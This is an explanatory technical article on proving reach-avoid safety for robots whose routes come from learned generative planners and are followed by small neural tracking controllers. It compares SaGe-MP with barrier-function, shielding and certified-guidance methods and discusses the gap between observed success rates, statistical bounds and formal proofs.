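# Formal reach-avoid guarantees for learned motion planners with neural tracking controllers

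## The reach-avoid problem and the division between planner and controller

Motion planning is the task of finding a route that takes a robot to a goal without hitting anything. Classical planners search or optimise over possible routes. Many newer planners are neural networks trained on example trajectories, among them diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a path is left. A learned planner can take an image or a sentence as input and propose several quite different routes for one task, but it does not guarantee that a route is clear of obstacles or that the robot can physically follow it.

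A reach-avoid guarantee is a proof that the robot ends in a goal region and never enters a forbidden one on the way. Such proofs are hard to obtain when the system contains a large neural network. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) proposed SaGe-MP (Safe Generative Motion Planning) to address this difficulty in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. They take a route from the large planner, use a much smaller network to steer the robot along it, and prove the reach-avoid property for the steering.

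### A robot crossing a room

Picture a wheeled robot that has to cross a room to a charging dock. Its state $x$ is the list of numbers that fixes its motion at one moment. For a vehicle of this kind Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use five: two position coordinates, a heading angle, a speed and a turn rate. The control input $u$ is the part the robot can choose, in their model a forward acceleration of up to 1 m/s² in either direction and an angular acceleration of up to π rad/s². The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state:

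$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

The index $k$ counts time steps. Nath and colleagues use steps of 0.1 seconds for their wheeled robot, so one line of $f$ adds 0.1 × speed × cos(heading) to the first position coordinate. The last argument, $w_k$, is the disturbance, which covers wheel slip, bumps in the floor and anything else the equations leave out. Its value is unknown in advance, and the analysis assumes only that it stays inside a bounded set $W$ at every step, with no probability distribution over $W$.

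Three more sets describe the task. The starting set $X_I$ contains every state the robot might begin in, such as any position on a patch of floor by the door. In one SaGe-MP test, it extends 1.5 units either side of a central point along both position axes, and the other variables start at fixed values. The safe set $S$ contains every state that breaks no rule, which here means the robot is clear of the furniture and within its speed limits. The goal set $X_G$ contains the states that count as arrival.

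Membership of $S$ concerns a single moment. A robot ten centimetres from a wall and heading straight for it at 1.5 m/s is still in $S$, but with braking limited to 1 m/s² it needs more than a metre to stop. Wang and colleagues call $S$ the constraint set for this reason, and keep the name "safe set" for states from which the robot can stay out of trouble. The property worth proving therefore has to cover whole trajectories:

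$$\text{for every } x_1 \in X_I \text{ and every sequence } w_1, w_2, \dots \text{ in } W:\quad x_k \in S \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K, \ \text{ and } \ x_K \in X_G$$

The engineer fixes the controller before either "for every" applies, so the same controller must handle the worst starting state and the worst sequence of disturbances, even one an adversary chose to cause a crash. With a horizon of $K = 100$ steps of 0.1 seconds each, the statement covers ten seconds, but only at the time steps themselves. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 centimetres between steps, far enough to hit a thin obstacle without violating the statement.

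This version of the property requires the system to be in the target at step $K$. *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020), a paper on software for systems with random disturbances, distinguishes this terminal-hitting problem from the first-hitting problem, in which the system may enter the target at any step $j \le K$ if it has satisfied its constraints until then. The first-hitting requirement is weaker. If $K = 100$, a robot that is at the dock at step 100 meets both requirements, but one that passes through the dock at step 60 and leaves meets only the weaker one. The step $j$ may also differ between trajectories, since a robot that starts near the dock gets there sooner than one that starts by the door. There may therefore be no single step at which every possible trajectory is in the target, which makes the weaker property awkward to check with the sets described below, because each set combines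 all trajectories at a given step.

Neither version requires the robot to stay at the goal. In *Fossil 2.0*, which presents a tool for constructing proofs about dynamical systems, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) point out that a trajectory satisfying a plain reach-while-avoid property may leave the goal after entering it and then enter the unsafe set. Their stronger "reach, avoid and remain" property adds a final set, containing the goal, which the system must never leave after arrival. Proving this requires a different argument, forward invariance: if every state in the final set leads to another state in the set, whatever the disturbance, then by induction the system never leaves. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys temporal logic as a language for robot specifications. In that notation, first arrival is "safe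 *until* at the goal", and staying at the goal adds an "*always*" from that point on. Nath and colleagues use the phrase "forward invariance" for their results on large starting sets, but the condition they check for those results stops at step $K$.

### Reachable sets

Simulation can test the property one trajectory at a time, and there are infinitely many trajectories. Reachability analysis follows all of them at once. Fix a feedback rule $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. The reachable set $R_k$ is the set of all states the robot can be in at step $k$, over all allowed starting states and disturbances, and it obeys a simple recursion:

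$$R_1 = X_I, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}$$

In these terms, the reach-avoid property is two containments, $R_k \subseteq S$ at every step and $R_K \subseteq X_G$ at the last step. In practice, nobody can compute $R_k$ exactly when $\pi$ is a neural network and $f$ is nonlinear. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, instead compute an over-approximation $\hat R_k$, a set that is certain to contain $R_k$ and is usually larger. If $\hat R_k \subseteq S$ at every step and $\hat R_K \subseteq X_G$, then the true reachable sets satisfy the same containments, which proves the reach-avoid property for the robot as its equations describe it.

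The reverse inference fails, as a one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows. A robot drives along a straight line, and $y$ is its sideways distance from that line in metres. At each step the controller removes half of the offset, $u_k = -0.5\,y_k$, and a disturbance $w_k$ of at most 0.05 shifts the result, so $y_{k+1} = y_k + u_k + w_k$. If the robot starts within 0.4 of the line, the true reachable set after one step is every offset up to 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

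Now take a cruder calculation. It bounds the correction first, at anything between −0.2 and 0.2, and then allows any correction to go with any offset. This gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65. The result is a valid over-approximation, but it includes the impossible case of a robot that is 0.4 to the left and steers further left. (Everett and colleagues avoid this shortcut for neural controllers for just that reason: the two extremes of control would not both apply at every state.)

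Suppose the robot, treated as a point for simplicity, has to pass through a doorway at this step. If the doorway leaves 0.7 on either side of the line, the computed set fits through it and the robot provably clears the frame. If it leaves 0.5, the computed set overlaps the frame, although the robot can never touch it. If it leaves 0.2, the computed set also overlaps the frame, but a collision is possible. The calculation returns "overlap" in both of the last two cases.

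A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A sound method can still fail to prove a true property, usually because its computed reachable sets are too loose. If a reachable set overlaps an obstacle, the engineer can try tighter bounds, a smaller starting set or another route, but cannot yet conclude that the robot is unsafe. Nath and colleagues are a little careless on this point in the SaGe-MP paper. In one of their tests, a simulated quadcopter flies past an obstacle, and a million random simulations produce seven collisions. The computed reachable set also overlaps the obstacle, and they write that this overlap certifies the possibility of a violation. The collisions do show that a violation is possible, because each is a counterexample, but the overlap alone does not. Manganaris and colleagues classify the deliberate search for such counterexamples as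 falsification, which can refute a property but guarantees nothing if it finds no counterexample.

### A planner for the route, a controller for the errors

So far the feedback rule $\pi$ has been a single block. Roboticists commonly split it in two, as Shen and Chou (2026) describe in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. A high-level planner outputs the reference, a sequence of states or positions $\tau = [p_1, \dots, p_K]$ for the robot to follow. A low-level tracking controller, which typically runs at a higher frequency, compares the current state with the reference and outputs a control input that reduces the difference.

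The planner decides whether the robot in the room passes the table on the left or the right. That decision depends on the whole room, and perhaps on a spoken instruction. Following the chosen route is a local task. When the wheels slip and the robot ends up some centimetres off the line, the controller steers it back without needing any information about the table.

When the planner and controller are separate, the planned path can be safe while the path the robot actually follows is not. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem, which arises because fast planners tend to use simplified equations of motion that the real vehicle cannot match. Learned planners can make it worse. Their paths may be dynamically infeasible, meaning that no sequence of allowed inputs would make the robot follow them exactly, for instance because a corner is too sharp for the robot's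 speed. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring a reference that satisfies the equations of motion and the control limits. Nath and colleagues do not require this of their planner. They ask only whether the trajectory that results from tracking the reference is safe, and that trajectory is feasible by construction because $f$ generates it.

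SaGe-MP fixes the plan before verification begins. If the planner produced a new route whenever the state changed, a proof would have to account for its response to every possible state. That would be impractical because generative planners often have millions of parameters, while verification tools can handle controllers with a few hundred neurons. SaGe-MP instead takes one reference $\tau$ from the planner and treats it as a constant. The system to verify is then $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi_\theta(x_k, \tau), w_k)$. Unless $f$ is itself a learned model, the only neural network in this system is the tracking controller $\pi_\theta$, which has at most about a hundred neurons. The calculation is the same whether the reference comes from a diffusion model or is drawn by hand. However, the guarantee covers only this reference. Another route through the same room needs its own reachable sets, and the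 planner itself remains unverified.

### Observed rates, statistical guarantees and proofs

Papers on robot safety use similar language for claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is an observed success rate, such as the fraction of trials in which the robot crossed the room. On its own, this rate is little evidence of how the robot will perform beyond those trials, especially when there were few of them. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, shows that ten successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%.

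A statistical guarantee uses failure counts from test runs to bound the failure probability with a stated confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, computes the largest failure probability compatible with the number of failures in $N$ test runs at a chosen confidence level. When no run fails, the bound $p$ solves $(1-p)^N = \delta$, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence. At 95% confidence, a thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million such runs, and no finite number of runs brings the bound to zero.

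*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities in guarantees of this type: the chance that a new trajectory falls outside the estimated reachable set, and the chance that the estimate is wrong because the samples happened to be unrepresentative. The methods it compares also require samples drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee holds in actual use only if the starting states and disturbances follow that same distribution.

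A proof over a set does not require a distribution, because it holds for each starting state in $X_I$ and each disturbance sequence in $W$, including combinations that random sampling would practically never produce. The quadcopter with seven collisions in a million runs shows how the three claims differ. Its observed success rate is 99.9993%, and the method used in *CORE-RL* would put its failure probability below roughly 13 in a million at 95% confidence. The reach-avoid property is still false, so no sound method could prove it. How much the failures matter depends on where they occur. If they all come from one corner of the starting set and the quadcopter always takes off from that corner, the average over the whole set understates its risk.

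A paper's terminology is a poor guide to which claim it makes. *CORE-RL* calls its statistical bound a reliability certificate. Xu and colleagues describe their check of a neural tracking controller as formal verification. Their task is almost the one defined above: drive a simplified car from a starting set to a target set in $N$ steps, under bounded disturbances, while avoiding the unsafe set. They prove that from each state in certain sets around the reference, some allowed input keeps the car on a safe course, but not that their trained network picks such an input. For that they rely on conformal prediction, which uses a batch of test runs to set a bound that a new run will respect with a chosen probability.

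The percentages in the SaGe-MP paper also need care because they measure different things. With a diffusion planner and a planar quadcopter, 78.5% of 126 sampled plans were safe when the quadcopter executed them without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the tracking controller followed them. Nath and colleagues compare these figures with a "certified" 100%, which is the share of starting states that are provably safe for a plan that has passed the check. Part of the improvement therefore comes from discarding the plans that did not pass.

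A proof also depends on conditions that a statistical guarantee may not need. It applies only to $f$ and $W$ as the engineer specified them. If the floor is more slippery than $W$ allows, the robot may leave its computed reachable sets even though the proof is correct. A bound estimated from trials of the physical robot on that floor would already account for the slipping.

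## Learned planners and attempts to make their plans safe

Each planner that Nath and colleagues tested takes a starting state, a goal and a task description, and returns a reference. The planners work differently, and their references go wrong for somewhat different reasons.

### How the planners produce a reference

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a learned velocity field. A network $\phi_\nu$ outputs a direction and speed of travel for every state $x$ and time $t$:

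$$\dot x = \phi_\nu(x, t)$$

A numerical solver plans a motion by moving a point from the start along the field. *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees* (2023) describes such a field, fitted to demonstrations and integrated with a standard Runge–Kutta solver. This training favors motions close to the demonstrations. The equation does not represent the robot's control limits, and obstacles affect it only through how the demonstrators steered around them. The network has to extrapolate when the start is far from any demonstration.

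Diffusion models generate the whole trajectory at once. During training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated trajectories and the network $\epsilon_\nu$ learns to estimate that noise. Planning begins with pure noise in the shape of a trajectory. At denoising step $t$, the network's estimate turns the noisy trajectory $\tau_t$ into a guess at the finished path:

$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{\tau_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\nu(\tau_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

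The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. The sampler adds a smaller amount of noise back to the guess and repeats. Because all points of the path change together, small errors do not build up from one point to the next, but nothing in the calculation ensures that point $k+1$ is reachable from point $k$.

Conditional flow matching also turns noise into a whole trajectory, but by solving a differential equation, $\dot z = \psi_\nu(z, t)$, from a noise sample $z_0$ to a finished path $z_1 = \tau$. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes this as transport from a source distribution to a target distribution. The variable $t$ measures progress through the generation process and is unrelated to time in the robot's motion. The equation therefore imposes no laws of motion on the path, even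 though it looks much like a neural ODE.

Vision-language models need no training on robot trajectories. Nath and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a picture of the scene with coloured dots at the start and goal, a coordinate system running from −1 to 1, and a description of the obstacles. In one prompt, all food and drink counted as obstacles except a burger, which the path had to cross. The model returned a short list of waypoints, and a program joined them with straight lines, leaving corners where a moving robot would have to change heading instantly. The waypoints also depend on how accurately the model locates objects in the picture. In a simulated test, the prompt forbade any path through the blue obstacles, yet only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even with the tracking controller following the plans. Vision-language models that output actions instead of waypoints can also cause collisions.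 In *MemVLN* (2026), a physical robot guided by one collided in 46.7% of 30 trials.

Training only on safe examples does not prevent collisions. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, trained two generators, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), on collision-free paths through a U-shaped maze. A GAN maps noise to a path in a single pass. Only 26% of the diffusion model's paths and 8% of the GAN's kept the required distance from the walls.

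Moving one point on an infeasible path changes which next points the robot can reach, so *DDAT* (2025) repairs the path in time order. It applies the most extreme control inputs to the current state, takes the convex hull of the resulting next states (the smallest convex shape that contains them), and moves the planned next state into that hull. If the dynamics have discontinuities, the true reachable set may not be convex, and the repaired path may still be infeasible. *PAD-TRO* (2025) instead tries randomly sampled control inputs and keeps the one whose resulting state is nearest the planned state. This makes every step feasible under the model, but the repaired path may end up some distance from the original.

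### The value of several routes

If half the demonstrators passed a table on the left and half on the right, a planner that fits one average path will run into the table. Diffusion and flow-matching planners can reproduce both routes because different noise samples produce different paths. In one quadcopter test, Nath and colleagues' diffusion planner passed either above or below the obstacle from the same small set of starting states. These alternatives are useful when one side is blocked, and they also reflect preferences in the demonstrations that no one wrote down as rules.

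A safety layer that certifies one route and always follows it discards the planner's other routes. The robot will pass the table on the left even when the planner has just proposed the right, perhaps in response to a spoken instruction. SaGe-MP limits this loss by storing a library of certified routes. Safety corrections can also damage a planner's repertoire less visibly, by pushing its paths away from anything it learned. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026) reports that moderate safety guidance during denoising improved a navigation planner's paths, while excessive guidance disrupted generation and made navigation worse.

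### Control barrier functions in the denoising loop

Guidance of this kind nudges the trajectory at each denoising step in the direction that lowers a penalty, for instance for closeness to obstacles. It makes unsafe paths less likely without ruling them out. A control barrier function replaces the penalty with an inequality. Choose a function $h$ that is non-negative on the states where the robot should stay, such as its distance to the nearest wall minus a margin. In discrete time, $h$ is a control barrier function if, from every state with $h(x_k) \ge 0$, some allowed input achieves

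$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge h(x_k) - \alpha(h(x_k))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(r) < r$ for positive $r$. With $\alpha(r) = 0.2r$, the robot loses at most a fifth of its remaining clearance per step, so one metre can shrink to 0.8 and then 0.64, but never below zero. The set where $h \ge 0$ is then forward invariant. A safety filter enforces the inequality by replacing the input that the planner or controller computes with the closest input that satisfies it.

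The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is "from every state". For a robot that controls only its acceleration, distance to a wall is not a valid $h$, because the robot may already be moving too fast to stop. A valid $h$ must take speed into account, and such functions are hard to find for nonlinear robots. A network can be trained to serve as $h$, but the usual training enforces the inequality only at sampled states, so it may not hold at others. In a SaGe-MP test, a learned barrier function kept only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs safe.

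SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, applies the barrier inequality between successive denoising steps. Ku and Lyu (2026) object in *PC-Diffuser* that denoising steps are not moments in time. The car never follows the intermediate trajectories, and the final waypoints can all be clear of obstacles yet describe a motion that no car could perform.

PC-Diffuser instead applies the inequality along a simulated drive. It models the car as a kinematic bicycle, with position, heading, steering angle and speed as the state and steering rate and acceleration as the inputs. The function $h$ is the gap between the car and another vehicle minus a safety distance. At each denoising step, a conventional tracking controller drives the model along the guess $\hat\tau_0$. Wherever the inequality would fail, the algorithm reduces the speed and leaves the steering unchanged, which alters the path's timing but not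 its shape. It then adds noise back to the corrected path and continues denoising.

The guarantee is that $h$ stays non-negative along the modelled drive. Ku and Lyu prove that a suitable speed always exists, because a stationary car does not move closer to anything. However, the theorem assumes that speed can be chosen freely, so the required braking may exceed what the car can do. Its formula for the change in $h$ also omits the motion of the other vehicle, which could drive into a stationary car. In practice, the positions of other vehicles are predictions from the same diffusion model, and the filter includes slack variables, so it can violate the inequality when it cannot satisfy it.

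Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser on 68 scenarios from the nuPlan driving benchmark, chosen because the unmodified planner crashed in every one. PC-Diffuser crashed in 10.29% of them. Choosing scenarios this way makes any change to the planner look better than it is, so a better comparison is with other safety methods, which crashed in 74% to 89% of the same scenarios. Correcting the path only once, after denoising, raised PC-Diffuser's collision rate to 16.91%, and replacing the tracking controller with a purely geometric adjustment raised it to 21.32%. Repeated correction takes five times as long as the unmodified planner and produces about two plans per second. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated traffic that sometimes closes in on the car from all sides. The theorem's conditions evidently did not hold in those runs.

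*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions only for guidance. It combines them with a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance to the goal that some input can always shrink by a fixed fraction. It enforces hard constraints with model predictive control (MPC), which optimises a sequence of inputs over a short horizon subject to the equations of motion. The model is discretised in time and control-affine, meaning that the input enters the equations linearly. During the last 10 of 20 denoising steps, the optimiser replaces the guided trajectory with a nearby one that obeys the model and satisfies $h \ge 0$ at each planned step. If it finds a solution, the plan is safe at those steps, provided the obstacles move exactly as assumed. There is no proof that it will find one, or that a safe plan will still exist at the next replanning.

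With a simulated robot arm and 20 evaluations per setting, D-SafeMPC reached the goal safely in 80% of cases with static obstacles and in 100%, 87.5% and 92.5% in three settings with moving ones. CoBL-Diffusion, an earlier planner that relies on barrier guidance alone, reached the goal in every static run but did so safely in only 5%. These results are strong evidence for hard constraints, but the evidence for adding barrier guidance to them is more mixed. An existing combination of diffusion and MPC without barrier guidance reached the goal safely in 90% of cases with static obstacles, better than D-SafeMPC, but did worse than D-SafeMPC with moving ones.

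Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, move the filter to the moment of execution. Their planner, SafeStreamingFlow, integrates a learned velocity field in physical time and produces a reference just one step ahead. A simple feedback controller computes an input to reach it, and a barrier filter adjusts that input before the robot applies it. The model has position and velocity as its state, and the input acts on acceleration. Since the current velocity already determines the next position, the input at step $k$ cannot affect clearance until step $k+2$. A high-order barrier function deals with this delay by applying the inequality twice:

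$$\psi_1(x_k) = h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) + \alpha_1(h(x_k))$$
$$\psi_2(x_k, u_k) = \psi_1(x_{k+1}) - \psi_1(x_k) + \alpha_2(\psi_1(x_k)) \ge 0$$

The condition $\psi_1 \ge 0$ means that the robot's present velocity is not reducing clearance too fast, and the filter chooses $u_k$ to maintain this condition. If $h$ and $\psi_1$ both start non-negative and the filter finds such an input at every time step, the modelled state stays safe throughout. Jang and colleagues do not prove that such an input always exists, and in their largest maze the filter occasionally found none. In 100 simulated warehouse runs with feedback, SafeStreamingFlow had a violation rate of 1%, against 19% for SafeDiffuser. It reached the goal in 51% of runs, against 34% for SafeDiffuser.

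### Shielding with a backup manoeuvre

A barrier function has to encode in advance which states the robot can still recover from, whereas shielding checks this by simulation. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known backup policy, which for a truck with a trailer is to brake to a standstill and stay there. For each input in a candidate plan, the algorithm computes the next state and simulates the backup policy from it. If that manoeuvre avoids obstacles and ends in a set of states where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, the algorithm accepts the input. Otherwise it discards the rest of the plan and follows the backup policy from the current state, which the previous check showed to be safe.

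By induction, a vehicle that starts in the indefinitely safe set never leaves the safe set, even after the plan ends. This guarantee lasts longer than the $K$ steps of a SaGe-MP proof, but it holds only from the one starting state for which the algorithm made the plan. The theorem also requires an exact nonlinear model $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$ with no disturbance, and assumes that motion between two safe time steps is safe. It does not guarantee that the vehicle reaches its goal, since a vehicle that stops halfway satisfies it.

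The planner uses diffusion without a learned network. It calculates each denoising update from the equations of motion and a cost function by simulating 20,000 candidate plans, and it shields every candidate and the final plan. Kim and colleagues ran 100 parking trials among 36 obstacles for each of three vehicle models. No trial violated a constraint. The success rate was 100% for both a car and a truck and trailer with direct speed control, and 98% for a truck and trailer with acceleration control. A version that only penalised collisions and jackknifing violated a constraint in 36% of trials with the speed-controlled truck and 19% with the acceleration-controlled truck. Shielded planning took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds on average.

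### Certified regions of a generator's latent space

Certified guidance, the method of Giacomarra and colleagues, restricts a generator's input, whereas the methods so far correct its output. If the starting position is fixed and the initial noise is the only source of randomness, a generator is a deterministic function $G$ from a noise vector $z$ to a path. The space of noise vectors is called the latent space. The aim is to find regions $B$ of this space in which every $z$ produces an acceptable path, and then draw noise only from them.

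A path is "acceptable" if it satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions such as "always at least this far from the obstacle" and "eventually within this square". The logic also assigns each path a number called its robustness, which is positive when the path satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The magnitude indicates how far the path could shift before the sign changed.

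The search starts from a random noise vector and climbs the gradient of robustness until it reaches a point $z^*$ with a good path. It then draws a box around $z^*$, initially extending 0.01 in each direction. A bound-propagation tool called auto_LiRPA passes the whole box through the generator and the formula, keeping guaranteed lower and upper bounds at every operation. The final output is 1 for a satisfied formula and 0 for a violated one. If its lower bound is 1, every point in the box yields an acceptable path. The box then grows by 0.005 at a time until the check fails or it meets an earlier box. The procedure restarts from new random points, up to 20 times for a GAN and 5 for a diffusion model, and takes $B$ as the union of the certified boxes. New noise comes from the original distribution $p$ cut down to $B$:

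$$p_B(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(B)} \ \text{ for } z \in B, \qquad p_B(z) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The restricted generator satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the restriction does not change the relative likelihood of any two remaining noise vectors. In a task with several obstacles, 9% of the original diffusion model's paths met the specification. Gradient guidance without certification raised this to 56%, and certified guidance raised it to 100%. After certification, the GAN takes about half a second to generate 200 acceptable paths, compared with 20 minutes for gradient guidance.

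Certification is slow. Checking one box takes about 2 minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model, even after Giacomarra and colleagues cut the diffusion model to six denoising steps and shortened its paths. They could not certify a diffusion model for their three-dimensional drone task. The boxes also cover very little of the latent space. For the obstacle task, that space has 30 dimensions, and a hypothetical box extending 0.05 either side of the origin in each dimension would contain about $10^{-42}$ of the original probability. The variety of plans depends on whether the boxes produce different routes. The GAN's latent space had distinct areas for left and right turns at a crossroads, whereas searches in the diffusion model's space kept ending in the same regions.

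SaGe-MP applies the same bound-propagation tool to the robot's motion along a fixed path, whereas certified guidance has no model of the robot. Each certified path in the obstacle task consists of 15 generated positions, and the proof does not show that a vehicle could move from one to the next.

### From a safe plan to a safe motion

Jang and colleagues tested whether safe plans stay safe when executed on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on its torso height. Three planners that impose barrier constraints on whole trajectories produced plans that respected the limit, but when the robot executed them, the violation rates ranged from 60% to 99% in the results table (46% to 85% in the text). SafeStreamingFlow, which filters each input as the robot moves, had no violations. When it planned without feedback on one simulated racing track, all its plans satisfied the constraints,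 but the violation rate in execution was 20%.

These failures come from differences between the planning model and the simulator. A disturbance $w_k$ causes the same problem, and none of the guarantees above accounts for one. For example, the barrier rule lets a robot use up to a fifth of its clearance per step. Suppose a disturbance can also push the robot 0.05 metres closer to the wall each step. If the robot starts with 0.1 metres of clearance, its own motion can reduce this to 0.08, and the disturbance can reduce it to 0.03. In the next step, the robot's motion can reduce the clearance to 0.024, and the disturbance can then push the robot past the boundary. A robust filter would have to enforce the barrier inequality for every $w_k$ in $W$. A shield's backup manoeuvre would also have to be safe for every disturbance in $W$, because a single simulated run would no longer cover every possible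 outcome.

A guarantee about a plan also holds for the robot's motion if the plan clears every obstacle by more than the robot can stray from it. Suppose the robot from the doorway example starts exactly on its line, with 0.2 metres of clearance on either side and a disturbance of up to 0.05 metres per step. Without feedback, the offset can reach 0.25 metres after five steps, enough for a collision. If a controller removes half of the offset at each step, the largest possible offset $e_k$ obeys $e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + 0.05$ and never exceeds 0.1 metres, so the same plan is safe under the same disturbance. Certified guidance could use such a bound if it certified a minimum robustness larger than the tracking error, but it checks only that the formula holds.

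The tracking controller therefore has to keep that error small for every starting state in $X_I$ and every disturbance in $W$, often while tracking a reference the robot cannot follow exactly. One way to reduce the error is to slow the robot down. When Sayar and colleagues moved to a physical arm, they scaled its dynamic limits to 5% so that it would follow the plan precisely enough, but they did not prove a bound on the remaining error.

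## The neural tracking controller and why it is kept small

The tracking controller in SaGe-MP is an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers, in most tests of 8 neurons each. At every time step it receives the differences between the next $N$ points of the reference and the robot's current state, and it returns a control input:

$$e_{k,j} = p_{k+j}-x_k \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, N, \qquad u_k = \pi_\theta(e_{k,1}, \dots, e_{k,N})$$

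The subtraction makes the input independent of the robot's position in the room. A robot ten centimetres to the left of a straight line produces the same list by the door as by the dock, so the network needs to learn that correction only once and can apply it to references that were not in its training data. Nath and colleagues trained a controller on references from a neural ODE planner and then used it, without retraining, on references from Gemini. Near the end of a reference, fewer than $N$ points remain, so copies of the last point fill the rest of the list, which amounts to a command to stay where the reference ends.

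Looking several points ahead lets the controller anticipate a bend. It also lets the controller recover the robot's own heading, which the subtraction removes. Suppose the next point is a metre north of the robot and has the same heading as the robot. The robot should drive forward if both face north, but if both face east, driving forward takes it away from the point. The differences in position and heading are identical in the two cases. With two or more points, the direction from one to the next shows which way the reference is going, and the heading difference then gives the robot's heading. This works only if the headings in the reference match the direction in which its positions move, which may not be true of an infeasible reference.

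A longer look-ahead makes the network's input longer but hardly affects verification. Let $W_j$ be the first-layer weights that multiply the $j$-th difference, and $b$ the first-layer bias. Before its activation functions, the first layer computes

$$b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,(p_{k+j}-x_k) \;=\; \Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,p_{k+j}\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\Big)x_k$$

Once the reference is fixed, the first bracket is a known constant at each time step. The state is then the network's only uncertain input during verification, and a new reference changes only the first-layer biases.

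None of this ensures that the controller will follow an unfamiliar reference well. Contraction-based controllers have a tracking bound for every feasible reference, whereas SaGe-MP has to check each one.

### Training by simulated tracking

To train the network, Nath and colleagues simulate it on example trajectories. From a starting state, the program applies the controller and the dynamics $f$ for $N$ steps and scores the result. In outline, the loss is

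$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( \|x_{k+j}-p_{k+j}\|^2 + \lambda_x\,\rho_x(x_{k+j}) + \lambda_u\,\rho_u(u_{k+j-1}) \Big)$$

The first term is the tracking error. The functions $\rho_x$ and $\rho_u$ are smooth penalties that grow as a state or a control input passes its limit, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_u$ scale them. Since $f$ is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in any network weight alters the robot's position several steps later, and gradient descent uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. Training requires only a trajectory to follow, not the right control input for each state.

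The penalties discourage violations but do not rule them out. This does not undermine the proof for state limits, because they are part of the safe set $S$ and the check will fail if the controller can still violate one.

Control limits are harder to handle because the reach-avoid property concerns only states. In the doorway example, the controller removes half of the robot's sideways offset at each step. Suppose the actuators can correct at most 0.1 metres per step. At an offset of 0.4, the controller commands a correction of 0.2 but the actuators deliver only 0.1, so the next offset can be as large as 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. A model without the limit gives 0.25. If the doorway leaves 0.3 on either side, a safety proof based on that model is valid for the model, but the real robot can still hit the frame.

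One remedy is to bound the network's output over each computed reachable set and check that it stays within the limits. The actuators then never clip a command, and the model without clipping is correct. Where the output can exceed the limits, the verified model has to include the clipping. *Reach-SDP* (2020), an early method for linear systems with neural controllers, does this by placing a projection onto the allowed inputs after the network. For separate lower and upper limits on each input, $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, the projection is itself a tiny network. It uses the common activation function ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise:

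$$\text{clip}(u) = \underline{u} + \text{ReLU}\big(\overline{u}-\underline{u}-\text{ReLU}(\overline{u}-u)\big)$$

With limits of ±1 and a command of 1.7, the inner ReLU gives 0, the outer one gives 2, and the result is 1. The formula reproduces clipping exactly at any single state, but Everett and colleagues warn that it can loosen the computed sets, because their method replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds. They also advise a flat lower bound for these two ReLUs, since a sloping one could let the computed inputs exceed the clipping limits. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) avoids the extra looseness with a type of set that represents ReLU networks exactly. The training penalty can also reduce the looseness. If the controller rarely commands more than the actuators can deliver, the two extra ReLUs usually behave as straight lines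 and add little looseness.

### Size and provability

Nath and colleagues trained tracking controllers of increasing size. The larger networks reproduced the example trajectories more accurately and, as expected, their true reachable sets were smaller, but their computed reachable sets were larger.

Enlarging a ReLU network can loosen the verifier's bounds. Over a given set of states, a neuron's input may be always positive, always negative, or positive for some states and negative for others. In the first two cases, the neuron is linear over the whole set and the verifier treats it exactly. In the third, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier must enclose its kink between straight lines, which adds slack. A larger network has more neurons that can be unstable, and slack from one layer widens the input ranges of the next.

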